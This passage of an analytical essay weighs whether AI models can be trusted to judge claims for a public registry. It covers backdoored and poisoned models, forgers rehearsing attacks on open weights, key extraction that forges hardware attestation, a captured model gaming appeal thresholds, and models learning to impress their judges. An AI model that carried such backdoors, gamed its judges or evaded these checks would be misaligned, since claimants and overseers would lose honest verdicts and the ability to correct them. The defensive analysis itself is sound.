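Defenders of the model can reply that human offices have most of these problems too. If a training manual tells officials to distrust photos without a date stamp, all 250 will reject the same honest families. Officials also consult the same land records and river gauge. Hall points out that the committees of financial firms that decide whether a borrower has defaulted have also faced criticism for opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes.

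Human judgments may no longer be independent of AI models. ICML's trap caught 506 reviewers who had used AI in their reviews after agreeing not to. They wrote 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and the organizers admit that the method probably caught only careless users. If the registry's officials quietly consulted the same chatbot, their 250 opinions would amount to far fewer than 250 independent judgments.

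This reply is strong against anyone who assumes that human errors are random. But it doesn't show that human errors are as uniform as a single model's, and the comparison depends on that. Suppose officials judge a million claims and get 5% wrong, and a second official repeats 30% of the first one's errors. Suppose the model gets only 2% of the same claims wrong but repeats 95% of its errors when a claimant applies again with slightly different wording. If everyone with a wrong verdict reapplies once, the officials leave 15,000 people with a wrong verdict and the model leaves 19,000, so the officials do less lasting harm despite their higher error rate. If a second official repeated half of the errors instead, the model would do less lasting harm.

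Those rates are invented, but a registry could measure the real ones before a law made the model's verdict final. It could take several thousand past claims that inspections or later court cases have settled, and give each one to two officials who don't confer. The model would also judge each claim twice, the second time with harmless changes in wording. The registry could then compare how often the officials and the model were wrong, how often the second judgment repeated the first error, and whether the errors fell on the same kinds of people. It should also include some claims with false gauge readings, to see whether the officials or the model noticed them more often.

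The accuracy studies from prediction markets can't settle this, because they don't measure how often a second, independent group of people would have made the same mistake.

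## Do open weights, signatures and attestation make the model trustworthy?

In his January 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that using an AI model as a judge poses a dilemma. If the model is closed, nobody outside can verify its inner workings, which makes it "no better than a centralized application". If the model is open, an attacker can download it, test attacks privately and use only the successful ones on the live system.

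Suppose one in 10,000 ways of wording a forged deed gets past the registry's model. A forger with a private copy who tests one wording a second will need about three hours on average, and the registry will see only the wording that works. If the weights are secret, the forger has to file about 10,000 claims, which is 1% of the registry's yearly total, and somebody would probably notice. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because the forger can practice on a similar open model, and some attacks that work on one model also work on another. Buterin, who prefers a design based on markets, was still worried in September 2025, when ForkLog quoted his prediction that people would plant demands for money wherever a funding AI might read them.

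With the closed model, by contrast, neither the family with the flooded house nor its lawyer can tell whether the model that rejected the claim is the one parliament approved. Outside auditors may not do much better. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that how well an audit works depends on the auditors' access, and that recent audits of leading systems had mostly limited auditors to sending questions and reading the answers.

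A model can be partly open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification inherited from open-source software. A registry could publish its system prompt and keep the weights secret, except for a copy given to court-appointed auditors. Forgers would then have no copy of the model to practice on, but the family would have to trust the auditors.

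### What a copy of the weights is good for

With an open-weight model, the registry can keep using one version indefinitely, and the developer can't alter that copy remotely. A bank or a university can run the same model on its own machines to check a disputed verdict. After a scandal, investigators can examine the weights, which most backdoor scanners require. The copies also survive if the developer goes bankrupt or loses interest.

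That independence is also a drawback, because the developer of an open-weight model can announce that a version is flawed but can't make anyone stop using it. Google, by contrast, could block eMudhra's keys in Chrome on the same day it stopped trusting them.

Open weights don't show what the developer intended the model to do. If the model slightly favors one building company, inspectors can't tell from the weights whether someone planted the bias or the model learned it from old rulings.

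No one can work backward from a model's weights to its training. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, and outsiders could verify little even with a full list of it. A second training run would cost about as much as the first and would almost certainly produce different weights, because the result depends on random choices, the order of the examples and the rounding done by thousands of processors. So an outsider who retrained the model and got different weights couldn't tell from the mismatch whether the original was trained as claimed.

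### Thompson's compiler

Software engineers have known for decades that clean source code, the text that programmers write, doesn't guarantee a clean program. The classic demonstration is Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). It concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, so programmers use an old compiler to build the next one.

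Thompson's trick had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it made the program accept a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this.
2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He built this version, installed it as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source code.

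From then on the source code was clean, but every compiler built from it contained both changes. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and that no amount of reading the source code would help.

Nobody can follow that advice literally, because nobody makes their own compiler, processor and operating system. David A. Wheeler later worked out a practical countermeasure in his PhD dissertation. An investigator builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source code again. If the final file matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless the second compiler has the same trick hidden in it.

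Much of this applies to AI models. The training data and training program are roughly the source code, and the weights are the machine code. Even if a registry read every past ruling in the training set and found no fault, it would not know what was in the weights, because someone could have altered them afterward. Clarke and colleagues also showed that poisoned examples can look harmless until someone mixes them with clean ones.

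A backdoor is harder for the registry to detect than it was for a Unix user in 1984. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) notes that an expert could find Thompson's extra instructions by analyzing the machine code, since they follow a definite logic. Weights contain no such instructions, and a developer can dismiss the bad behavior as a hallucination. Wheeler's countermeasure doesn't help either, because it needs a process that gives exactly the same result every time.

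The registry may be better off in another respect, because Thompson's change copied itself perfectly and a change to a model may not. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested an attack on AI coding agents that write new versions of themselves. The attacker poisoned the benchmarks the agents used to measure their progress, but success also depended on how the agent improved itself and on the disposition of the model inside it, and the attacker controlled neither. This is somewhat reassuring for a registry that lets its current model help prepare the next one, though an unreliable attack can still work.

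Thompson's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which the registry can do only if it knows who they are.

### Signatures and release logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint to vouch for that exact file.

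The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a widely used standard for signing models. In *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), an OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI work, explains that the standard exists because nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and the alternative is a "chain of custody" from training to use. He mentions security researchers who uploaded fake versions of Meta's Llama models to show that a familiar name is not enough reason to trust a model, and interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs. A signature would expose the fake Llama models but not the sabotage, because the developer would have signed the sabotaged model.

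Signing software is free, and at a gigabyte per second a computer needs about 12 minutes to compute the fingerprint of a 700-gigabyte model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its catalog since March 2025, and according to Maruseac, Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, now adds signatures at upload and checks them on its servers. But operators still have to check signatures by hand when a server downloads a model, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), so a busy operator can skip the check.

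A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings that determine how the model receives its input. An attacker can then change the model's behavior without touching a signed file. Signing the whole package and checking it each time the model runs stops this attack, but few projects do so.

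Some organizations use a method that takes less computation, in which the sender creates a code and the receiver checks it with the same shared secret. *Modelstamp* (2026), which offers this as an option, warns that anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, and that an old code stays valid. Ordinary signatures also stay valid, so a host could load last year's version of the registry's model, with a flaw that forgers have since learned to exploit, and the developer's signature would still pass.

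A public release log makes this easier to catch. Sigstore, a free signing service, already records signatures in a log that works much like Certificate Transparency. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how Sigstore ties each signature to the signer's online identity through a short-lived key, so signers have no long-term key to lose. If the law allowed the registry to run only the newest logged version, the host couldn't go back to an old one, and the developer couldn't give the registry a special version without leaving a log entry. This would work even for a closed model, because the log could hold a fingerprint of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them.

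The log would show that a release happened, but not what had changed or why.

Maruseac's group wants future signatures to carry further claims, such as a model's score on a test or the fact that one model is a compressed copy of another. The format it first considered puts each claim on its own line, and Maruseac concedes that somebody could delete a line. A developer could use this to hide a bad test result.

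### A malicious package with valid provenance

Google (2023) acknowledged, while promoting model signing, that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. Users can answer some of the remaining questions from provenance records, but a record can be entirely accurate even when the file is malicious, as users of the JavaScript package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen found out on 28 August 2026.

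The package, which helps programmers connect websites to data services, has about 150,000 downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen*. That evening an outsider got the project's own release system to publish ten malicious versions in about 20 minutes. The attacker didn't need a maintainer's password or a stored access token (Sharma, 2026, *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*). When installed, the malicious versions ran code that searched for credentials. They were available for about three hours (Wiz, 2026, *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack*).

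Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* confirms that the malicious release had valid provenance. The record was genuine and correctly identified the project's real release system as the package's builder. npm, the registry that distributed the package, warns in *Generating provenance statements* that provenance doesn't guarantee a package is free of malicious code. Provenance links the package to its source code and build instructions, which developers can then judge for themselves.

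Three weeks earlier, the poisoned versions of keyv also had valid provenance. In May, a worm that started in TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, had spread through packages with valid provenance, and Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) calls it the first documented worm to do so. Signatures have failed in a similar way for longer. Enyedi recalls how attackers put malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds, which sent them through its signed distribution channel to roughly 18,000 organizations.

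OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* recommends build services that isolate each job and sign records the job can't tamper with. This protects against false records, but the August attacker didn't need one because the system accepted the malicious code as legitimate input.

Provenance still helped afterward by pointing investigators straight to the faulty release system. Checking the file size might have helped sooner, since Sharma reports that one of the malicious versions was 5.7 megabytes, while the version before it was 42 kilobytes. A size check would not detect altered weights in a model, because the altered model is exactly as big as the original.

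The registry would face the same problem if someone slipped false rulings into its training data. An accurate provenance record would list the poisoned dataset, the training software and the date. The record would help after someone discovered the poisoning, because officials could look up which versions of the model had been trained on that dataset. Maruseac describes a tool, GUAC, that could do this automatically across many models.

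### Rebuilding the file

A stricter check, called a reproducible build, is to make the file again and see whether it comes out the same. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of packages passed continuous rebuild tests in one recent release of Debian, the Linux system that had accepted the XZ backdoor into its test versions. Anyone can rebuild a package that passed and compare it with the official one, without trusting whoever built the original.

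Outsiders can't realistically repeat a large model's training run, but they could check a later step, the making of compressed copies. Many people run these copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. The developer signs the original weights, but somebody else usually makes the compressed copy, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the file that runs. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that only shows who made it.

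Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies in one popular format on Hugging Face. Two contained no model, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild the file exactly, although the original weights and other data were available for up to 148. The format has no field for the missing details.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. Using only the published descriptions, they succeeded with one. When they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight came out identical on an ordinary PC processor, and five on an Arm processor. The eighth came from an older release, and they never found the combination of software and machine that had produced it.

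One of those settings controls how the computer rounds. A program that multiplies two numbers and adds a third can round after each operation or only once at the end, and some processors round once by default. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale that the compression program uses for a whole block of weights. Rounding after each operation made the results agree across the tested machines, and the compressed model's score on a standard language test got worse by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. So the fix has little downside, and people mostly need to record how they compressed the model.

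If the check doesn't require an exact match, the checker has to decide how much difference to accept. In Liu and Tsai's tests, someone could make tiny changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or about three million weights in the model they used, and stay within the range of variation expected without tampering. Their statistics also missed a change aimed at one sensitive part of the model. They conclude that the check should require an identical file.

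Even an identical file only shows that nobody tampered with the compression. If the original weights had a backdoor, a perfect rebuild would reproduce it. Researchers have also made models that behave well in their original form but badly once compressed. This is Thompson's problem again, except that the compression program itself does nothing malicious.

### When two honest runs disagree

Rounding also affects the verdicts. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. It gets 100 if it starts with the 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 if it adds the small numbers first, because 100.8 rounds up. A language model does billions of such additions for each fragment of text, and their order can depend on the server's load.

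This usually makes no visible difference, but if "accept" and "reject" are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse the verdict. If one early word of the reasons changes, the rest of the text can change too. In 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large open-weight model the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 text fragments. The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the load, and repeated the test, which gave 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test, the rewritten calculations took about 60% longer.

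That expense would be worthwhile for the registry. Suppose the family's lawyer reruns the claim on a university's copy of the model and gets "accept", although the official verdict was "reject". The lawyer suspects interference, and the registry blames rounding. Unless runs repeat exactly, neither side can prove its case, and a dishonest operator can blame rounding every time. With exact repeatability, a single mismatch is enough to start an investigation.

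The registry would have to publish the details needed for a rerun, including the software version, the processor type and any setting that controls randomness. It would also have to fix the randomness setting before receiving the claim, so that an operator couldn't try several values and pick a verdict.

### Hardware attestation

Rerunning a claim requires a copy of the weights. Hardware attestation is meant for cases where the family's lawyer doesn't have one, or where nobody wants to repeat the work. The manufacturer puts a private key in the processor. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and that software can fingerprint the weights and the system prompt. The processor signs the fingerprints, and the lawyer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with those in the release log.

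Attestation adds little delay. In tests published in 2024, switching on the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI, slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. But the registry would need engineers who could set up attestation properly. If it covered the serving software but not the prompt, it would not detect a changed prompt, and the prompt is the easiest thing to change.

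Attestation assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody can extract the key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix showed that the second assumption can be wrong. Their attack, TEE.fail, used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract keys from fully updated Intel processors. With those keys they could forge attestations, including some for work on NVIDIA's processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally don't promise protection against that. But the host always has physical access and is one of the parties the registry is meant to check.

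Attestation works best against a remote intruder or a careless administrator. To protect against the host itself, the registry would need guards, cameras or surprise inspections at the data center on top of attestation. Attestation also makes the chip manufacturer a second trust anchor, quite possibly in a foreign country.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not require a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. Each time the model runs, the host computes a proof that the committed weights produce the given output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

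This removes part of Buterin's dilemma, because forgers get no copy of the model to practice on, and the family can still confirm that the approved model judged its claim. His essay discusses this kind of cryptography and its main drawback, the extra computing it requires.

The computing needed for a proof has fallen far enough to be worth estimating. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took under 15 minutes on a single processor to produce a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. One pass can cover a whole verdict if the text isn't too long. At that speed, the registry would need about 29 processors running continuously to prove all of its 2,700 daily verdicts. If only one claimant in 20 asked for a proof, two processors would be enough. Newer methods are probably faster, but a registry would probably want a much larger model, and claims with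 many photographs would take longer.

The proofs depend on mathematical assumptions and on complicated software, which can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did. They also require the model to use whole-number arithmetic, so the registry would have to test that version of the model rather than the one the developer released.

A proof of inference shows only that the host did the arithmetic correctly. If the committed weights had a backdoor and a forged deed contained the trigger, the host could produce a valid proof that the model had accepted the deed.

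### Five threats

None of these methods checks the claim itself. Signatures can help a little with evidence if the camera or river gauge that records it also signs it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how a standard for signing media can reveal tampering with a photo or dataset. But a photo of a staged flood can carry a valid signature, and if somebody did warm the thermometer at the Paris airport, a signature on its reading of 21.9°C would also have been valid.

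A biased owner is hard to stop, because the owner can sign the biased model, log it and prove that it ran. Open weights help most against this threat, since auditors can swap the names on old bids and rerun them through the model without the owner's permission. That is a good reason for a public registry to prefer an open model, even though forgers will practice on it. The registry can defend against forgers with inspections and land records, but outsiders have few other ways to catch a biased owner.

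The table assumes that somebody actually carries out each check.

| Threat | Open weights | Signatures and logs | Provenance and rebuilding | Hardware attestation | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | Outsiders can rerun claims and compare | Expose an unsigned or unlogged file | Can tie a compressed copy to the original | Shows which file ran, unless the host forges it | Shows which weights gave the verdict |
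| Changed prompt | Help only if the prompt is public too | Work if they cover the prompt | Work if the record covers the prompt | Works if the fingerprint covers the prompt | Works if the proof covers the prompt |
| Poisoned training | Investigators can search for it, with mixed success | No help | Help to find affected models afterward | No help | No help |
| False evidence | No help, and forgers can rehearse | Signed photos and readings help a little | No help | No help | No help |
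| Biased owner | Auditors can test for favoritism | Show each release, but not the bias | Show how the owner built it, but not why | No help | No help |

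## Do several models or human appeal remove the single point of trust?

Signatures and attestation can show which model ruled on the family's flooded house, but not whether the ruling was correct. To check the ruling, the registry could get another opinion, for example from two more models, a body of voters or a human official. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes from the first model and answer to different people.

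### Three models and a shared mistake

Suppose three models each get 5% of claims wrong, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

The registry would issue 7,250 wrong verdicts a year instead of 50,000.

Now suppose that three of the five percentage points are errors that all three models share, perhaps because they all learned to classify photos from a certain cheap phone as doctored. The majority repeats every one of those errors. Voting removes most of the others, since two models rarely make independent errors on the same case, so the majority is wrong about 3.1% of the time, or 31,000 times a year. Adding a hundred more models that share these errors would not bring the rate below 3%.

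Kota's May 2026 study shows how much a real panel of models gains. He tested his three models separately on 1,189 Kalshi questions and also combined their answers in several ways. All three models worked from the same sources.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 76.1% |
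| Three independent models of about this accuracy, in theory | About 91% |

The best panel got only 12 more questions right than the best single model. Meta's Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek's model got wrong. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The correct answer was "yes", and the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered "no" because no source said outright that the bill had become law.

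In the debate, each model answered alone, then read the other two models' answers and reasons and could revise its own. This changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Kota blames the poor result on confident but wrong models persuading correct ones, but a net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of about seven percentage points. The models were already doing worse before they saw one another's reasons. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without debate. The debate didn't help, but something else about the debate version probably caused most of the drop.

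### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying it again because AI-written code is cheap.

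*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of the method. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

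Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

The students had found the same parts of the problem hard and, as far as anyone knows, hadn't copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults the researchers had analyzed by then all involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers didn't prevent them.

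Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The experiment did test only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. The researchers concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work.

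### How many opinions is a panel worth?

AI models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the effect with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

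independent judges. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always fail together. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar models joined, the panel could never be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

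When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A family told that nine models had unanimously rejected its claim would naturally think the case hopeless, even though this evidence shows that unanimous decisions can be wrong.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem of shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models from competing companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, at picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, made the panel's errors more independent but its majority vote slightly less accurate.

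In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models grade plans in which another model chose software tools for an office task. A fixed program supplied the correct grades. The six judges ranged from small open models to leading closed ones, yet they scored within about four percentage points of one another on the hardest tasks when they had no reference answer. Part of this came from the instructions, which told judges to give full marks by default. But changing that default made little difference when the plans came from capable models.

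| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Did the panel beat its best member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | 3 | 1.4, by the same formula | Yes, by 1 point |
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 2.2 | Barely, 72.0% against 71.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 1.4 | Barely, if at all |
| Verma and colleagues, hardest tasks | 6 | Not calculated | No, 79.5% against 79.8% |

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed each individual judge, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. With a panel, the registry also doesn't need to know in advance which model is best, which it could learn only from claims whose true answers it already had.

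People may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favors people, because people also supplied the right answers.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Two programs can be useful even if neither can outvote the other. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for part of its wing controls and disconnected the system if their results differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Neither system needed to determine which program was right, because each had a safe fallback.

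The registry's equivalent of a red signal would be to send the claim to an official. Disagreement between models is a good reason to do that. In Kota's panel, unanimous answers were right 88% of the time and split ones only 58%. But 114 of the 203 questions that the majority got wrong were unanimous, so checking for disagreement would have missed more than half of the errors.

He got a better result by also asking how confident the models were. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time, but only 47% of the questions met that standard. At the registry, officials would have to decide the other 526,000 claims a year, which would take about 132 of the 250 officials in the earlier comparison. The panel would still make mistakes on about 10,000 of the claims it decided alone. The real figures might be worse, because he set the confidence cutoff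 using the same questions he tested it on.

### One captured model among three

A panel protects better against capture than against shared errors. Suppose someone bribes the developer of one model so that it always votes the way the briber wants. The briber controls every verdict if that model is the only one, but on a panel of three, the briber also needs at least one of the other two models to be wrong. If each of those errs independently on 5% of claims, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

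That protection covers only the weights. The registry's staff would probably give all three models the same system prompt and documents, and send every claim through one gateway, the kind of program that attackers took over at LiteLLM. Whoever controls the prompt, the documents or the gateway controls all three votes. The briber can also choose which bid to push. If the two uncompromised models are open, the briber can test wordings privately until one of them gives the wrong answer.

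Having a second model review the first model's work creates a further problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier check can change a second AI judge's verdict, even when that judge can inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims would also lose useful corrections, because some of those claims are right. It would be safer for a registry to withhold each model's output from the others until all of them have ruled.

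### Appeal by vote

Gensyn proposes allowing appeals to a vote of token holders instead of adding more models. Anyone can call a vote after the model gives its verdict, and only a large majority can overturn it. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the idea, but it has published the mathematics.

Call the model's error rate ε and the share of votes needed to overturn a verdict α. An attacker who wants a false result has two kinds of opportunity:

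- If the model is right, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the attacker has to overturn the verdict and needs a share of at least α.
- If the model is wrong, the attacker only has to stop the other voters from correcting it. A share slightly above 1 − α is enough.

Each opportunity gets a score, which is the chance that it arises multiplied by the share of votes that the attacker can do without. The system's vulnerability is the higher of the two scores:

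max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

Raising the threshold α makes it harder to overturn a correct verdict but easier to protect a wrong one. The two scores are equal when α = 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate. The vulnerability is lowest at that point, at ε(1 − ε). For a model with a 5% error rate, the best threshold is therefore 95%.

| Votes needed to overturn (α) | To overturn a correct verdict, an attacker needs | To protect a wrong verdict, an attacker needs just over | Vulnerability at ε = 5% |
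|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 19% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 4.95% |

The last column is a score for comparing designs, not the probability that an attack succeeds.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The model's error rate has to be known, and it must not depend on who has bet what. Everyone except the attacker has to vote honestly and know the right answer. Knowing the right answer is hard in real disputes. If honest voters each recognized a wrong verdict 90% of the time, about 90% of them would typically vote to overturn it. With a 95% threshold, the wrong verdict would usually stand even without an attacker.

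The formula works worst against a captured model. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, so the designers set the threshold at 95%, and then someone uses a backdoor to get one false verdict. That verdict is certain to be wrong, but overturning it still takes 95% of the votes, so anyone with slightly over 5% can block the correction. In a vote of the registry's 250 officials, 13 would be enough. Some individual UMA voters have had far more than 5% of the votes.

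Gensyn's own theorem covers this situation, though Gensyn applies it to UMA and not to captured models. If an attacker can influence the first verdict, no threshold does better than a simple majority, which has a vulnerability of one half. The 95% rule is therefore right for a model that nobody has captured, but voters can't tell from the verdict whether the model has been captured.

One proposed refinement would make capture easier to exploit. The model would output an estimate of its chance of error in each case, and the threshold would adjust to match. Gensyn requires these estimates to be accurate and independent of the bets, but a captured model could output 0.1%, which would raise the threshold to 99.9% and let almost any voter block a correction.

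### Buterin's market and jury

In September 2025, Vitalik Buterin favored an open market to which anyone can contribute a model (The Daily Hodl, 2025). Others can check the models' answers, and a human jury evaluates some of them. He calls this "inherently more robust" than building in a single model, because several models are available at any time and outsiders can earn money by spotting faults.

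The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has run contests that use a small version of this idea to divide funding among software projects and to identify fake accounts. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, by a foundation employee, explains the method with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but can grade only 100. AI models compete to grade the rest, and the organizers score them against the teacher's grades.

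Paying outsiders to challenge verdicts is the best part of the design. Random spot checks would rarely find 20 corrupt verdicts in a million, but a losing bidder or a rival model's owner knows which verdict looks odd and has a reason to challenge it. This works for large contracts, but few speculators would spend a day investigating why a model rejected one family's flood claim.

The market would also need a jury to rule on roughly 3,400 claims to tell a model that is right 96% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, if the two models' errors don't overlap. A model that scores well has learned to agree with the jury, and the jury can be wrong. Buterin himself warns of systems that learn to impress their judges, in remarks quoted by AMBCrypto.

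Somebody still has to decide which models may enter, how to score them, which claims go to the jury and who sits on it. If anyone can enter a model, one company could submit ten versions of the same model under different names. If an official chooses the jurors, that official becomes a target for bribery. Drawing jurors by lot from a large public list would help if people outside the registry could watch the draw, as they can watch ICANN's key ceremonies. Choosing jurors by how many tokens they own would bring back the problem with UMA's voters.

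The jury may also be less independent than it looks. Buterin wants a human jury as the source of truth but expects jurors to be "aided by all the LLMs", according to AMBCrypto. If all twelve jurors consulted the three leading models in the test by Hossain and colleagues, they would get three answers equivalent to about 1.4 independent opinions. AI agents could also replace human voters. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post from a rival project, describes his February 2026 idea that personal AI agents, trained on each member's past actions, should vote in online organizations. Such agents might reflect their owners' different values, but on questions of fact they would probably share the errors of the models they run on.

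### Appeal to a human official

The family with the flooded house would probably prefer to have a person judge their case. An official can visit the house, listen to the neighbors and admit that the rule is unclear. Whether an appeal offers any of this depends mainly on how much time officials have and how willing they are to overrule the model.

Most people who are refused don't appeal. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* cites figures from KFF, a health policy organization, on private insurers in Medicare, the US health program for older people. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. The figures are second-hand and don't separate decisions made with AI from others. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the success rate doesn't mean that four in five refusals were wrong.

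If the registry's model wrongly rejected 20,000 claims a year and 11.5% of those claimants appealed, even a perfect appeal office would correct only 2,300 of the errors. The actual share who appeal might be higher, because people who know they are right have more reason to complain. Wrongly accepted claims would reach the office even less often, because the people they harm may not know about them or may be too frightened to complain.

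Having officials check every verdict would avoid this problem but use up the savings. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) covers a British trial in universities and colleges. According to the first results, AI grading may not save academics time in the long run if they stay in charge.

Officials who do review a verdict may defer to it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that a person had graded it and others that an AI system had. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave corrected marks that were 22% further from the right one than those of teachers who thought it came from a person. When the grade was too lenient, what they were told about its source made no detectable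 difference.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that, in a study of more than 1,300 Greek teachers, the younger, better-qualified and more technologically confident ones were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A registry would probably hire similar people to review appeals. A wrongful rejection resembles a harsh grade, so their deference to the AI would harm the families who most need a correction.

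The size of the effect surely varies with the task. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) reports that people reviewing decisions about sharing money were no more likely to overrule an AI system than a person. This result doesn't settle whether people defer to AI, but it doesn't support the hope that they are especially suspicious of it.

Warnings may help a little. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterward they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. But both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and it is easier to report noticing errors than to correct them.

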